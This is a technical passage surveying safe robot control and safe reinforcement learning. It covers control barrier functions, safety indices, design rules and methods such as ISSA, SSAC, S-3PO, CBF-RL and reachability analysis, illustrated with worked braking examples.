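With a single constraint and no limits on the size of the action, the solution is a formula. Let e be the amount by which a_w breaks the limit, that is, dφ/dt under a_w plus η(φ). If e is zero or less, the robot takes a_w unchanged. Otherwise it takes

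a = a_w − e w / ‖w‖², with w = G(s)ᵀ∇φ.

The vector w points in the direction of action change that raises φ fastest. The correction moves the action in the opposite direction, just far enough to meet the limit.

When Singletary and colleagues repeated their two-obstacle test with a control barrier function, the robot reached the goal without oscillating at every value of α they tried, and it took smaller detours. They also proved that a designer can turn any suitable repulsive potential U into a barrier function, b = 1/(1 + U) − δ with a small δ, but cannot always do the reverse. *A Comparative Study of Artificial Potential Fields* (2024) shows that repulsive potentials are themselves barrier functions of an older, "reciprocal" kind, which grow to infinity at the boundary of the safe set. Ames and colleagues usually prefer the newer kind because it is still defined when the system is outside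 that set.

However, a barrier function does not plan a route. In one of Singletary and colleagues' experiments, a drone whose target was behind a wall stopped safely in front of the wall. *Robot Safe Interaction System for Intelligent Industrial Co-Robots* (Liu and Tomizuka, 2018) therefore uses two controllers in robots that work near people. A long-term planner looks for an efficient path using a rough prediction of the person's movements, and a short-term safety controller changes the next action if that path has become unsafe. The paper compares the planner to deliberate thinking and the safety controller to a reflex. This design avoids the excessive caution of a planner that tries to allow for everything a person might do over a long period. In reinforcement learning, the policy takes the planner's place.

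### How the methods differ

Liu and Tomizuka's safety controller uses the safe set algorithm, which they introduced in 2014. The table compares this algorithm with potential fields, control barrier functions, the sliding mode algorithm, and Wei and Liu's sublevel safe set algorithm. The sliding mode algorithm pushes the action in the direction that lowers φ fastest whenever φ is zero or more. The table follows the simplified versions in Wei and Liu's framework. An η of −∞ means there is no limit.

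| Method | When it can change the action | Correction | η(φ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential field | φ ≥ 0 | A push away from the obstacle, c times the slope of φ | None |
| Sliding mode | φ ≥ 0 | A push of −c w, with c large enough that φ always falls | None |
| Safe set algorithm | φ ≥ 0 | The smallest change that makes φ fall at a rate of at least η₀ | η₀ if φ ≥ 0, otherwise −∞ |
| Control barrier function | Any state | The smallest change that satisfies dφ/dt ≤ −αφ | αφ |
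| Sublevel safe set | φ ≥ 0 | The smallest change that satisfies dφ/dt ≤ −αφ | αφ if φ ≥ 0, otherwise −∞ |

Suppose a robot sets its own velocity directly and would drive towards a wall at 1.5 metres per second if unrestricted. Let φ = 1 − d, where d is its distance from the wall in metres. A barrier function with α = 1 per second limits its approach speed to d − 1, so the robot starts to slow down at 2.5 metres and keeps slowing as it nears the 1-metre line. Under the safe set algorithm with η₀ = 0.5, it drives at full speed to the line and then has to back away at 0.5 metres per second. The sublevel method also lets it drive at full speed to the line, but then only requires it to stop.

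In a potential field with c = 1, the robot crosses the line and keeps approaching at 0.5 metres per second. With c = 5, it moves backwards at 3.5 metres per second. The sliding mode algorithm prevents the collision by requiring c to be above 1.5, but a large c still makes the robot back away too fast.

### Why the system stays inside the safe set

The proof of forward invariance for a control barrier function takes one line. If the system always satisfies dφ/dt ≤ −αφ, then

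d/dt (e^(αt) φ) = e^(αt) (dφ/dt + αφ) ≤ 0.

The product e^(αt) φ therefore never rises, so φ(t) ≤ e^(−αt) φ(0). If φ is zero or less at the start, it stays that way. If the system starts outside the set, for example after a sensor error, the same inequality means that φ falls by at least 95% within three seconds when α = 1 per second.

Under the safe set algorithm, φ cannot rise through zero and become positive, because it must fall whenever it is zero or more. A system that starts with φ(0) > 0 returns to the safe set within φ(0)/η₀ seconds, whereas the barrier condition only guarantees that the system gets ever closer to the set. *Safety Index Synthesis with State-dependent Control Space* (2023) treats both forward invariance and return within a finite time as essential for provable safety.

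Both proofs assume that the controller reacts continuously, that it calculates dφ/dt correctly, and that a permitted action exists in every state it reaches. Whether the last assumption holds depends on the choice of φ.

### Why distance alone fails

The robot in the wall example could change its velocity instantly. In cars, drones and most robot arms, actions control acceleration instead. If φ = d_min − d, where d_min is the required distance, then dφ/dt is the speed at which the robot approaches the obstacle, which no action can change instantly. If the robot reaches d_min at 2 metres per second, dφ/dt is 2 whatever action it takes, and the safe action set is empty.

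*Safety-critical control for autonomous systems* (Cohen, Molnar and Ames, 2024) describes this in general terms. The distance to an obstacle shows which states are acceptable now, but a controller can keep the system within the set defined by that distance only if the action directly affects velocity.

The solution is to include the closing speed in φ, so that acceleration appears in dφ/dt. For collision avoidance, *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses the safety index

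φ = σ + d_minⁿ − dⁿ − k ḋ.

Here ḋ is the rate of change of distance, which is negative as the robot approaches. The parameter k sets the weight on closing speed, σ adds a margin, and n changes how quickly danger grows as distance shrinks. With n = 1, the index is g + kġ + σ, where g = d_min − d is the constraint function and ġ is its rate of change.

Ames and colleagues derive almost the same formula by starting with b₀ = d − d_min and requiring that its rate of change plus p times b₀ be zero or more, for some positive p. Dividing this sum by −p gives the safety index with n = 1, σ = 0 and k = 1/p. Carnegie Mellon University's *Research Overview*, which describes the work of Changliu Liu's laboratory, accordingly calls the safety index a nonlinear variant of such "high-order" barrier functions.

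A robot that starts farther away than d_min cannot get closer than d_min while φ ≤ 0. At d = d_min, φ ≤ 0 implies that ḋ is at least σ/k, so the distance is already growing. The condition does not guarantee this minimum distance for a robot that starts closer, because φ can be low at close range if the robot is moving away fast.

### A braking example

Take n = 1, d_min = 1 metre, σ = 0.1 metres and k = 0.5 seconds. For a robot driving straight at a fixed obstacle with closing speed v, the index is

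φ = 1.1 − d + 0.5v.

At 2 metres per second and a distance of 3 metres, φ is −0.9, and the safe set algorithm leaves the robot alone. At 2.1 metres, φ reaches zero. If the robot brakes at B metres per second squared, then

dφ/dt = v − 0.5B.

With a maximum braking of 4, this is 2 − 2 = 0, so full braking is just enough to stop φ from rising. As the robot slows down, φ falls. After a quarter of a second, the robot is 1.725 metres from the obstacle, moving at 1 metre per second, and φ is −0.125. The robot stops after half a second, 1.6 metres from the obstacle.

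To hold φ at zero, the robot has to decelerate at 2v, so it needs full braking only for the first instant. It can then ease off as it slows, gradually approaching a distance of 1.1 metres from the obstacle. A robot that used distance alone would start braking at 1 metre and stop half a metre from the obstacle, inside the forbidden zone.

The index also makes the robot brake earlier than necessary. At 2 metres per second, the robot needs only 0.5 metres to stop, so it could safely start braking 1.5 metres away. The index makes it brake 0.6 metres before that point. The margin σ accounts for only 0.1 metres of the difference. The rest arises because the index uses a linear term, 0.5v, to allow for a braking distance that grows with the square of speed.

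### The design rule

The example works because k is well matched to the robot's brakes. With the same index, a robot moving at 6 metres per second reaches φ = 0 at 4.1 metres from the obstacle but needs 4.5 metres to stop. Even under full braking, φ rises at a rate of 4, and the robot hits the obstacle.

*Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* derives a condition that rules this out. It requires that in every state with φ ≥ 0, some available action keep φ from rising. For a robot heading straight at the obstacle and braking at its maximum rate B_max,

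dφ/dt = n dⁿ⁻¹ v − k B_max.

This is zero or less if n dⁿ⁻¹/k ≤ B_max/v. The left-hand side is largest at the greatest distance at which φ can still be zero, where dⁿ = σ + d_minⁿ + kv. Both sides are least favourable at the top speed v_max. Substituting these values gives the design rule:

n (σ + d_minⁿ + k v_max)^((n−1)/n) / k ≤ B_max / v_max.

Driving straight at the obstacle is the worst case, because a robot approaching at an angle can also reduce φ by turning away. If the robot is standing still or moving away, it can keep φ from rising without accelerating or turning.

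With n = 1, the rule reduces to k ≥ v_max/B_max. In the braking example, this minimum is 2/4 = 0.5 seconds, exactly the value of k. The robot with a top speed of 6 metres per second needs k = 1.5 seconds. The larger k makes it more cautious at all speeds. At 2 metres per second, for example, it has to react at 4.1 metres instead of 2.1.

With n = 2 and the original top speed of 2, the rule requires k to be at least about 2.45. The robot then reacts at 2.45 metres at full speed and at about 1.05 metres when almost stationary. With n = 1 those distances are 2.1 and 1.1 metres, so in this case a higher n makes the robot react from farther away at high speed and from slightly closer at low speed.

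The rule guarantees only that the robot can stop φ from rising. The safe set algorithm requires φ to fall at a rate of η₀, for which the same calculation with n = 1 gives k ≥ (v_max + η₀)/B_max. The proof also assumes that the robot can combine any available acceleration with any available rate of turn, that at most one obstacle is critical at a time, and that the time between control decisions is negligible. Speed and braking are measured relative to the obstacle, so a person who accelerates towards the robot reduces the robot's available braking.

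### Other ways to find an energy function

Ames and colleagues describe a way to respect actuator limits that can avoid the extra caution. The designer picks an evasive manoeuvre, such as full braking, and defines the barrier function as the smallest margin that would occur if the robot started the manoeuvre now. In the braking example, this is b = d − 1 − v²/8 during an approach, so the robot starts to brake at 1.5 metres, the latest safe point. Complicated machines may have no such formula, in which case the controller has to simulate the manoeuvre and estimate how the margin changes with the state. This takes much more computation as the number of state variables grows.

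Researchers also use computers to search for energy functions. If the equations of motion are polynomials, sum-of-squares programming can find a polynomial φ and prove that it satisfies the conditions. Liu's laboratory has tried this method, hand-derived rules, and evolutionary search. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the simple energy functions these methods produce have strong guarantees but can make robots overcautious. Neural networks gave less cautious control and worked on problems with more than ten dimensions, but without a guarantee.

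Cohen and colleagues consider the difficulty of finding a barrier function to be the field's main weakness. They write that researchers have defined many types for different conditions but have given much less attention to how to construct one. This often limits the method to fairly simple systems.

### The Wei and Liu benchmark

Wei and Liu compared the methods in a simulator they built, in which a robot and a simulated person each move through a series of goals. They used four robots: a ball, a wheeled robot, a two-joint arm and a four-joint arm. They trained the human model on recordings of three volunteers. In the main comparison the simulated person did not react to the robot, so every method was tested against the same movements and none could benefit from the person stepping aside. Each method ran through 40 scenarios of 30 seconds, with 20 control decisions per second and random noise.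 All the methods used the same index, φ = d_min² − d² − kḋ, and Wei and Liu varied its parameters as well as those of each method.

Efficiency was the number of goals the robot reached. A separate safety score penalised fast movement towards the person at close range, even without a collision. The published formula for this score also rewards moving away, so an approach and a retreat over the same distance nearly cancel out, however fast the approach. This makes the score hard to interpret. The table shows a simpler measure, the highest efficiency each method achieved without a collision.

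| Method | Ball | Wheeled robot | Two-joint arm | Four-joint arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sublevel safe set | 7.23 | 3.13 | 0.96 | 5.23 |
| Control barrier function | 6.07 | 2.73 | 0.37 | 2.53 |
| Safe set algorithm | 5.17 | 2.37 | Collision | 4.53 |
| Sliding mode | 5.37 | 3.23 | 0.39 | 5.83 |
| Potential field | 2.50 | Collision | 0.03 | 4.10 |

Wei and Liu's own sublevel method came first or second with every robot. Sliding mode came first with the wheeled robot and the four-joint arm, which Wei and Liu had not expected. Potential fields scored lowest with the ball and were the only method with which the wheeled robot collided, but they scored higher than control barrier functions with the four-joint arm.

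With lenient parameters, the safe set algorithm was more efficient than the control barrier function because it intervened only near the person, while the barrier function could intervene at any distance. With strict parameters, both intervened often, but the barrier function did better because most of its corrections were small, while the safe set algorithm required the energy to decrease at the same rate every time. The sublevel method combines the safe set algorithm's late intervention with the barrier function's graded response.

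The collision under the safe set algorithm is consistent with the proof of forward invariance, because the proof assumes continuous control and exact knowledge of dφ/dt, and the benchmark had neither. The framework also assumes that the robot can take actions of any size, so the results do not test how well the methods work when the robot's brakes are weak. Each score comes from the parameters that worked best in these scenarios, but a designer would have to choose parameters before knowing what situations the robot will encounter.

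### What each method needs to know

Unlike Lagrangian methods, energy-function methods require knowledge of how actions affect danger, and the more precise the correction, the more knowledge they require.

Potential fields require the least information. The controller needs the distance and direction of each obstacle, and the designer needs a rough idea of the robot's braking ability to choose d₀. The sliding mode algorithm requires knowing which change of action lowers φ, and this depends on G. The designer must also know how fast φ could otherwise rise to make c large enough. Control barrier functions and the safe set algorithm normally need both f and G as explicit equations, because they calculate the smallest sufficient correction.

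Cohen and colleagues point out that most models only roughly describe the real machine. They recommend designing the barrier function for a much simpler model and using a separate controller to make the machine track the resulting safe commands. For a drone, the barrier function can treat velocity as the action and output a safe velocity for the flight controller to follow. The safety guarantee then depends on how closely the drone tracks that velocity.

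*Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* replaces the equations with a simulator or a trained neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. If the wanted action is unsafe, the algorithm searches outwards from it in several random directions, doubling its step until it finds a safe action. It then repeatedly halves the interval between the last unsafe action and the first safe one to locate the boundary, and picks the boundary action closest to the wanted one. If this search fails, the algorithm tries finer and finer grids of actions until it finds a safe one. The designer still has to know the top speed and maximum braking to apply the design rule.

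A neural network model makes the index itself harder to design. *Safe Control with Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2021) notes that engineers who understand the equations of motion can work out a suitable safe set by hand, but that a network is too hard to interpret for this. The paper proposes computing the set automatically before the robot operates.

All these methods depend on how other people and vehicles move, because their movements change φ too. Liu and Tomizuka state that their system guarantees safety only under certain assumptions about human behaviour, since a person can always deliberately collide with an arm bolted to the floor. They advise factories to combine the system with robots whose mechanical design limits the harm from a collision.

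## Training a policy with an energy function

Putting an energy-based filter around a policy that is still learning raises two problems. To reject an unsafe action in advance, the filter has to predict the action's effect, but learning agents usually start without equations of motion. The policy may also never learn to avoid mistakes that the filter always corrects, which would make it unsafe without the filter.

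Some algorithms use predictions to correct each action before the agent takes it. Others put the energy condition into the training objective, so the policy itself learns to keep φ low. The second group needs no model, but the agent has to learn the effects of its actions by trying them, and its early policies can cause violations.

Learning algorithms act in discrete time steps, so they limit φ(s′), the energy of the next state, instead of dφ/dt. The barrier condition becomes φ(s′) ≤ (1 − α) φ(s), with α between 0 and 1. The condition of the safe set algorithm becomes

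φ(s′) ≤ max(φ(s) − η, 0),

where η is the smallest decrease allowed per step when φ is high. With η = 1, a state with φ = 3 must lead to one with φ of at most 2. From φ = −3, any action that keeps φ at or below zero is acceptable, whereas the barrier condition with α = 0.5 would allow φ to rise only to −1.5.

### RL-CBF: a rough model with a margin for error

Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, start from a rough model and improve it during training. Their algorithm, RL-CBF, describes the environment as

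s′ = f(s) + G(s)a + u(s),

where f and G are the designer's model and u is everything that the model leaves out, such as friction. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a function to data and gives a margin of error at each point, estimates u from the gaps between predicted and observed states. The margin shrinks as the agent collects data, so the filter becomes less cautious.

At each step, the filter finds the smallest correction to the proposed action that satisfies

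predicted φ(s′) + margin of error ≤ (1 − α) φ(s) + ε.

Cheng and colleagues use energy functions that are linear in the state, which makes this a quadratic program. The slack variable ε carries a very large penalty, so it rises above zero only when no available action meets the condition, for example because a motor is too weak. The filter then picks the action that comes closest to meeting it. If ε never exceeds ε_max, the system may leave the original safe set but stays within the slightly larger set φ ≤ ε_max/α.

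Cheng and colleagues conclude that if ε is always zero, the system stays in the safe set with probability 1 − δ, where δ is the chance that the true u lies outside the margin. A margin of two standard deviations gives 95% confidence. But that figure applies to one state at a time, and the proof requires the margin to hold in every state the system visits. If the errors were independent, a 95% margin would fail at least once in more than 99% of runs of 100 steps. A single failure might not take the system out of the safe set, but the chance of leaving it during a run could still be higher than δ.

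RL-CBF also changes how the policy learns from corrections. Suppose a policy's action would drive a car into an obstacle, and the filter steers the car around it. A standard algorithm would base the next policy on the uncorrected action, although the car never took it. RL-CBF trains a second network to reproduce the sum of past corrections and adds its output to the policy's action, so the next proposed action starts close to the last safe behaviour. The filter still checks the combined action, so errors in the second network do not weaken the safety guarantee.

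In one simulated test, the agent had to balance a pendulum using a model whose values for mass and length were 40% too high. The filter kept the pendulum within one radian of upright throughout training. Under the first policy the pendulum hovered at the edge of the safe region, but by the end of training the filter no longer had to intervene. In another test, the agent drove the fourth car in a line of five, using a model that left out drag and gave inaccurate predictions of the neighbouring drivers. With the filter, the gap between cars never fell below the required 2 metres, while almost all trials without it had collisions. One of the two learning algorithms never found a good driving policy, but the filter still kept it safe.

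### ISSA: searching for the edge of the safe action set

RL-CBF needs a model in which the action enters linearly. The implicit safe set algorithm (ISSA) avoids this requirement by using a simulator or learned model to search outwards from the proposed action, with a procedure called AdamBA (adaptive momentum boundary approximation).

In the earlier braking example, ISSA needs nine simulator queries to find a safe action. The robot is 2.1 metres from an obstacle and moving at 2 metres per second, so φ = 1.1 − d + 0.5v is exactly zero. Suppose that a time step lasts 0.1 seconds and the policy's chosen action is not to brake. Braking at B metres per second squared gives φ(s′) = 0.2 − 0.055B, so with η = 0 the robot needs a B of at least 3.64. ISSA does not have this formula, so it tests 0.25, 0.75, 1.75 and 3.75, doubling the step each time, and only the last is safe. It then halves the interval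 between 1.75 and 3.75 five times, with one query each time, and settles on 3.69.

Doubling the step can take the search past the maximum braking of 4. With a first step of 0.5, the search tests 0.5, 1.5 and 3.5, and the next value would be 7.5. ISSA then stops searching in this direction. If every direction fails, it uses its grid of actions to find a safe one, say B = 4, and searches the line between that action and the original one. It finds that 3 is unsafe, then locates the boundary between 3 and 4 by repeated halving.

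*Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves that this search always finds a safe action if the safe action set has some width in every dimension. That action may not be the closest safe one overall. The search can also be slow in the worst case, because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With ten points per dimension, a robot with two controls needs up to 100 queries, and one with eight needs up to 100 million.

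The design rule in the previous section assumes a negligible time step. For longer steps, the same paper gives a second rule, with n = 1 and a margin σ greater than the distance the robot can close in one step. At 2 metres per second and 0.1 seconds per step, σ must exceed 0.2 metres, so the 0.1-metre margin in the braking example would be too small. The second rule also covers robots that start outside the safe set. Such a robot could circle an obstacle at a constant distance and never return to the safe set, so ISSA adds a component that makes it speed up or turn.

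The proofs assume a deterministic environment, at most one critical obstacle at a time and an exact simulator. Under these conditions, ISSA guarantees safety from the first step of training, and it had no violations in Safety Gym.

### SSAC: the energy condition as a constraint on the policy

ISSA must query its simulator whenever the proposed action is unsafe, even after training. *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2021) trains the policy to satisfy the energy condition by itself. Its method, safe set actor-critic (SSAC), maximises expected reward subject to φ(s′) ≤ max(φ(s) − η, 0) in every state where an episode can start. In practice, SSAC trains on all the states in the agent's stored experience.

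Without a model, the agent cannot calculate φ(s′) for an action it has not taken. SSAC therefore trains a critic to predict by how much an action breaks the condition:

Q_c(s, a) ≈ φ(s′) − max(φ(s) − η, 0).

A positive value means the action is unsafe. SSAC sets the critic's discount factor to zero, so the critic predicts only the next step, and the agent can measure the correct value after every action. One step is enough because a valid φ already accounts for later danger. An ordinary cost critic estimates all future costs, so it relies on its own estimates for later states, which may be wrong.

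This critic also learns from safe steps. Suppose the robot in the braking example is 2.5 metres from the obstacle, moving at 2 metres per second, so φ = −0.4. The table shows three possible actions and their results 0.1 seconds later.

| Action | New distance | 0-or-1 cost | Target for the SSAC critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake fully | 2.32 metres | 0 | −0.42 |
| Keep the same speed | 2.30 metres | 0 | −0.20 |
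| Accelerate at 4 metres per second squared | 2.28 metres | 0 | 0.02 |

The 0-or-1 cost is the same for all three actions, but the SSAC critic learns that braking is safer than keeping the same speed and that accelerating breaks the condition. A safe policy keeps producing data from which the critic can learn these differences, so the agent does not need new violations to retain what it has learned about danger.

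The condition applies separately in each state, and a continuous environment has infinitely many states. SSAC therefore uses a multiplier network λ(s), which outputs a price for each state. The policy minimises

E[ κ log π(a|s) − Q(s, a) + λ(s) Q_c(s, a) ].

The first term encourages random exploration, with a strength set by κ. It comes from soft actor-critic, the standard algorithm that SSAC extends. The second term favours high reward, and the third penalises actions that raise φ too much. The multiplier network raises λ(s) where Q_c is positive and lowers it where Q_c is negative. Far from obstacles, λ(s) can fall to nearly zero, which leaves the policy free to pursue reward. In a CMDP with a budget of zero, by contrast, the standard multiplier can never fall.

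Ma and colleagues prove that training converges to a locally optimal policy if the environment is deterministic, a safe action always exists, and the multiplier learns much more slowly than the policy. A policy that starts in a safe state and satisfies the condition exactly never violates the constraint. The guarantee does not cover training, and SSAC violated the constraint a few times early on. The policy loss also averages Q_c over random actions, so the condition can hold on average in a state even if some possible actions break it.

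### Learning the energy function as well

RL-CBF, ISSA and SSAC all rely on the designer to supply a valid φ. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy*, learn the parameters σ, n and k of the safety index together with the policy. They measure how far an index is from being valid by the average amount by which even the best policy breaks the condition:

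J(φ) = E[ max(0, φ(s′) − max(φ(s) − η, 0)) ].

If a safe action exists in every state, J(φ) is zero.

The multiplier network already contains the information needed to reduce J. If a state has a safe action, the policy can learn to take it, and the penalty in that state disappears. Otherwise, λ(s) rises until it reaches a cap, λ_max. Once the policy and multiplier have converged, the only penalties left come from states in which the index fails, and they total λ_max J(φ). The algorithm can therefore train the policy, multiplier and index with one loss, adjusting the policy and index to lower it and the multiplier to raise it. The policy learns fastest and the index slowest, so the policy and multiplier can adapt to each change in φ.

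For the faster robot in the previous section, k = 0.5 was too small, so the multiplier climbs to its cap in the states where φ rises even under full braking. The algorithm increases k because a larger k makes braking lower φ more, and it stops at k = 1.5, the value that the design rule gives. The designer does not have to know the robot's top speed or braking power.

In Safety Gym, this method was the only one compared that reached zero violations in every task. With a hand-chosen index, the same algorithm still had violations when the obstacles were large, and with an index based on distance alone, it had the worst safety record of all. In a simple collision-avoidance task, Ma and colleagues used exhaustive sampling to find states with no safe action, which hardly overlapped with the states the agent visited. The proof shows convergence only to a local optimum, where J may not be zero. States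 that the agent rarely visits also have little effect on the index.

Minimising J does not stop an index from being too cautious. In the example, k = 3 would also give J = 0, but the robot would react to obstacles from much farther away. The reward cannot correct this directly, because φ appears only in the constraint and the reward term has no gradient with respect to it. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Synthesize Efficient Safety Certificates for Learning-Based Safe Control using Magnitude Regularization*, add a penalty on the size of the index:

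p (σ + d_min)ⁿ + q k, with p, q > 0.

This pushes the parameters down, while states without a safe action push them up. In a simulation of two aircraft, the learned unsafe region was smaller than the one from joint synthesis but still covered every truly unsafe state. In four Safety Gym tasks, the method's violations fell to zero, and it earned 8% to 61% more reward than the best alternative that also had zero violations.

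The extra penalty never disappears, so it can hold the parameters slightly below the values that a valid index needs. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier convergence proof no longer applies. They tried three settings of p and q in one task, and the learned parameters satisfied the design rule in all three.

A formula with three parameters cannot match every safe set. In a simple task, the safe set that Ma and colleagues learned covered only part of the largest set that any policy could keep safe, which they calculated numerically. A neural barrier function replaces the formula with a network that can represent more complicated shapes. Earlier methods trained such networks on states already labelled safe or unsafe, or used a known model or an existing controller to find actions that lower φ. The design rule does not apply to a network, and good results on sampled states do not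 rule out failures in states that were not sampled. Researchers can train several networks and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes 2026 research that uses such groups of networks to route data through computer networks with minimum service standards.

### S-3PO: learning from prevented violations

A filter may be too slow for a robot's onboard computer, or it may depend on a simulator that is available only during training. In such cases designers want to train behind a filter and then remove it. Sun, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learn With Imagination*, do this by penalising the policy for violations that the filter prevented. Their algorithm, S-3PO, uses the ISSA filter and calculates an "imaginary cost" for each proposed action:

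Δφ = φ(s′) after the proposed action − φ(s′) after the corrected action.

In the ISSA example, not braking would have led to φ = 0.2 and the corrected action leads to φ ≈ 0, so the imaginary cost is 0.2. Braking at 3 instead of 3.69 would have an imaginary cost of only about 0.04. The agent learns how dangerous each proposed action would have been without carrying it out.

Other methods subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter acts, either a fixed amount or one proportional to the size of the correction. A fixed penalty is the same for slight and severe mistakes, and the size of a correction is a poor measure of danger because the same change in steering matters more near an obstacle. In a test on one task, the imaginary cost led to fewer violations than a cost based on the size of the correction.

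S-3PO requires the largest imaginary cost in an episode to be zero on average. Reinforcement learning works with sums, so the algorithm tracks the highest cost so far, M, and counts only increases above it, max(Δφ − M, 0). If the costs in an episode are 0, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.2, the increases are 0, 0.1, 0 and 0.1, which add up to the maximum of 0.2. Each update then resembles one in constrained policy optimisation.

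During training, the filter gives the same guarantee as ISSA, under the same assumptions. Sun and colleagues prove that, after training, an episode with exactly zero imaginary cost is identical with and without the filter, because the filter never acts. If the policy still needs an occasional correction, removing the filter can lead the robot into states it never visited in training. Sun and colleagues leave the analysis of this case to future work. In their tests without the filter, the average cost was close to zero.

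### CBF-RL: from simulation to a humanoid robot

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) also trains a policy with a filter and then removes the filter. CBF-RL, which is a different algorithm from RL-CBF, is designed for humanoid robots, which have so many joints that a full model is hard to use in a filter.

The filter uses a much simpler model, in which the action is a velocity and the robot moves exactly as commanded. The smallest correction then has the closed formula given in the previous section, so there is no need to solve an optimisation problem at every step. This saves time when training runs in many simulated environments at once. CBF-RL also adds a safety term to the reward, which encourages the policy to propose actions that need no correction. Yang and colleagues argue that the filter and the reward term complement each other, because a policy trained with only the filter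 may come to depend on it, while a reward term alone does not prevent unsafe actions during training and is sensitive to its weight.

The closed formula assumes continuous time, but the simulator advances in steps of length Δt. Yang and colleagues prove that after j steps

φ(sⱼ) ≤ (1 − αΔt)ʲ φ(s₀) + μ/(αΔt),

where μ is the largest error from treating φ as a straight line during one step. The last term is the most by which a robot that starts in the safe set could leave it. It shrinks to zero with the time step, because μ shrinks faster than Δt. For a smoothly curved φ, halving the time step roughly halves it. Yang and colleagues consider steps of 0.01 seconds or less short enough. The proof covers the simplified model with the filter switched on. It does not cover the full robot, or the policy after training.

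The evidence for the trained policy is experimental. Yang and colleagues tested the effect of each part in a two-dimensional navigation task with random variation in the agent's motion. They then trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation, with randomly varied physics, and transferred the policies to the real robot without further training. The robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs with no filter, under commands that would have made ordinary policies fail. They also report safer exploration and faster learning. The experiments show that a policy can retain safe behaviour on real hardware, but they do not establish an upper limit on how often it will fail.

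### What the designer must supply

To compute the safety index for collision avoidance, the agent has to know its distance from each obstacle and how fast that distance is changing. Ma and colleagues argue in their SSAC work that this adds no extra requirement, because an observation without this information would not fully describe the state. A self-driving car can measure both quantities with laser sensors or estimate them from other sensor data. For harms that do not depend on a measurable distance, the designer has to find another quantity that rises before the harm occurs.

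ISSA and S-3PO test several actions from the same state, so their simulator must be able to return to that state after each test. Ma and colleagues could not run ISSA on their own driving task because the traffic simulator, SUMO, cannot reset vehicles to an earlier state. A learned model of the environment would avoid the problem, but errors in the model could make the filter accept unsafe actions.

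The table compares the requirements. "Yes" in the fourth column means the method guarantees safety during training under the assumptions described above.

| Method | Model or simulator | Energy function | Safe during training | Filter after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-CBF | Rough equations, which the agent improves | Supplied by the designer | Yes, with high probability | Yes |
| ISSA | Resettable simulator or learned model | Formula with parameters from the design rule | Yes | Yes |
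| SSAC | None | Formula with parameters from the design rule | No | No |
| Joint synthesis and magnitude regularization | None | Formula with learned parameters | No | No |
| S-3PO | Resettable simulator or learned model, during training only | Formula with parameters from the design rule | Yes | No |
| CBF-RL | Simple equations of motion, during training only | Supplied by the designer | Yes, in the simplified model | No |

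## Learning which states can be kept safe

A designer writes the formula for a safety index before training, and the set it protects can leave out states that could be kept safe or include states that can't. In the braking example, the index makes the robot brake earlier than necessary at 2 metres per second and too late at 6. Reachability methods compute the feasible set itself instead of approximating it with a formula.

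In *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022) found both kinds of error in one task. A simulated drone had to follow a circle while keeping its altitude between two limits. With a barrier function, the policy treated any vertical movement as unsafe, so the drone only flew horizontally. With a safety index, the drone flew above the upper limit. Yu and colleagues chose both functions' parameters from experience rather than by a design rule. Better parameters might have avoided these errors, but finding them takes prior knowledge that reachability methods are designed not to need.

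### The reachability value

The reachability value of a state is the worst value of the constraint function g that the agent will meet from there onward if it acts as safely as possible:

V_g(s) = min over policies of max over t ≥ 0 of g(sₜ).

The subscript g distinguishes V_g(s) from the reward value V(s). If V_g(s) is zero or less, some policy starting from s can avoid violations forever, so s is in the feasible set. If V_g(s) is positive, every policy starting from s will eventually violate the constraint.

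For the robot in the braking example, V_g = 1 + v²/8 − d, where d is the distance to the obstacle and v is the closing speed. When the robot is 2.1 metres away and closing at 2 metres per second, V_g is −0.6, because full braking would stop it 0.6 metres outside the forbidden zone. At 1.4 metres and the same speed, V_g is 0.1, so a violation is inevitable.

The agent does not have to examine the whole future at once. The worst moment is either now or later, so

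V_g(s) = max( g(s), min over actions of V_g(s′) ).

The continuous-time version of this recursion is a Hamilton–Jacobi equation, which gives Hamilton–Jacobi reachability its name. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) describes this method as one of the most widely used approaches to reinforcement learning with hard constraints. Engineers traditionally solve the equation on a grid of states. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) states that this works for up to about five continuous variables. With 100 grid points per variable, a five-variable grid has 10 billion points.

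### A five-cell corridor

Consider a corridor of five cells with a pit in cell 5. In cells 1 and 2, the agent can step left, step right or stay. Cells 3 and 4 are icy and slope towards the pit, so the agent slides one cell right at each step whatever it does. It cannot leave the pit. Let g be −4, −3, −2 and −1 in the first four cells and 1 in the pit.

The computation starts with the guess V_g = g and applies the recursion to every cell. Cell 4 leads to the pit, so its value becomes max(−1, 1) = 1. On the next pass, the value of cell 3 becomes max(−2, 1) = 1. Cell 2 keeps its value of −3, because the agent can stay there or step left. The two icy cells have positive values, although an agent in either of them has not yet violated the constraint, so the feasible set consists of cells 1 and 2.

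### Making the recursion learnable

Starting from a different guess can give the wrong answer. If V_g is 5 in every cell, the recursion gives max(g, 5) = 5 everywhere, so the guess never changes and even cell 1 looks unsafe. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, identify this problem and solve it by discounting the future. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, bring the idea to standard learning algorithms with the recursion

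V_g(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ max( g(s), min over actions of V_g(s′) ).

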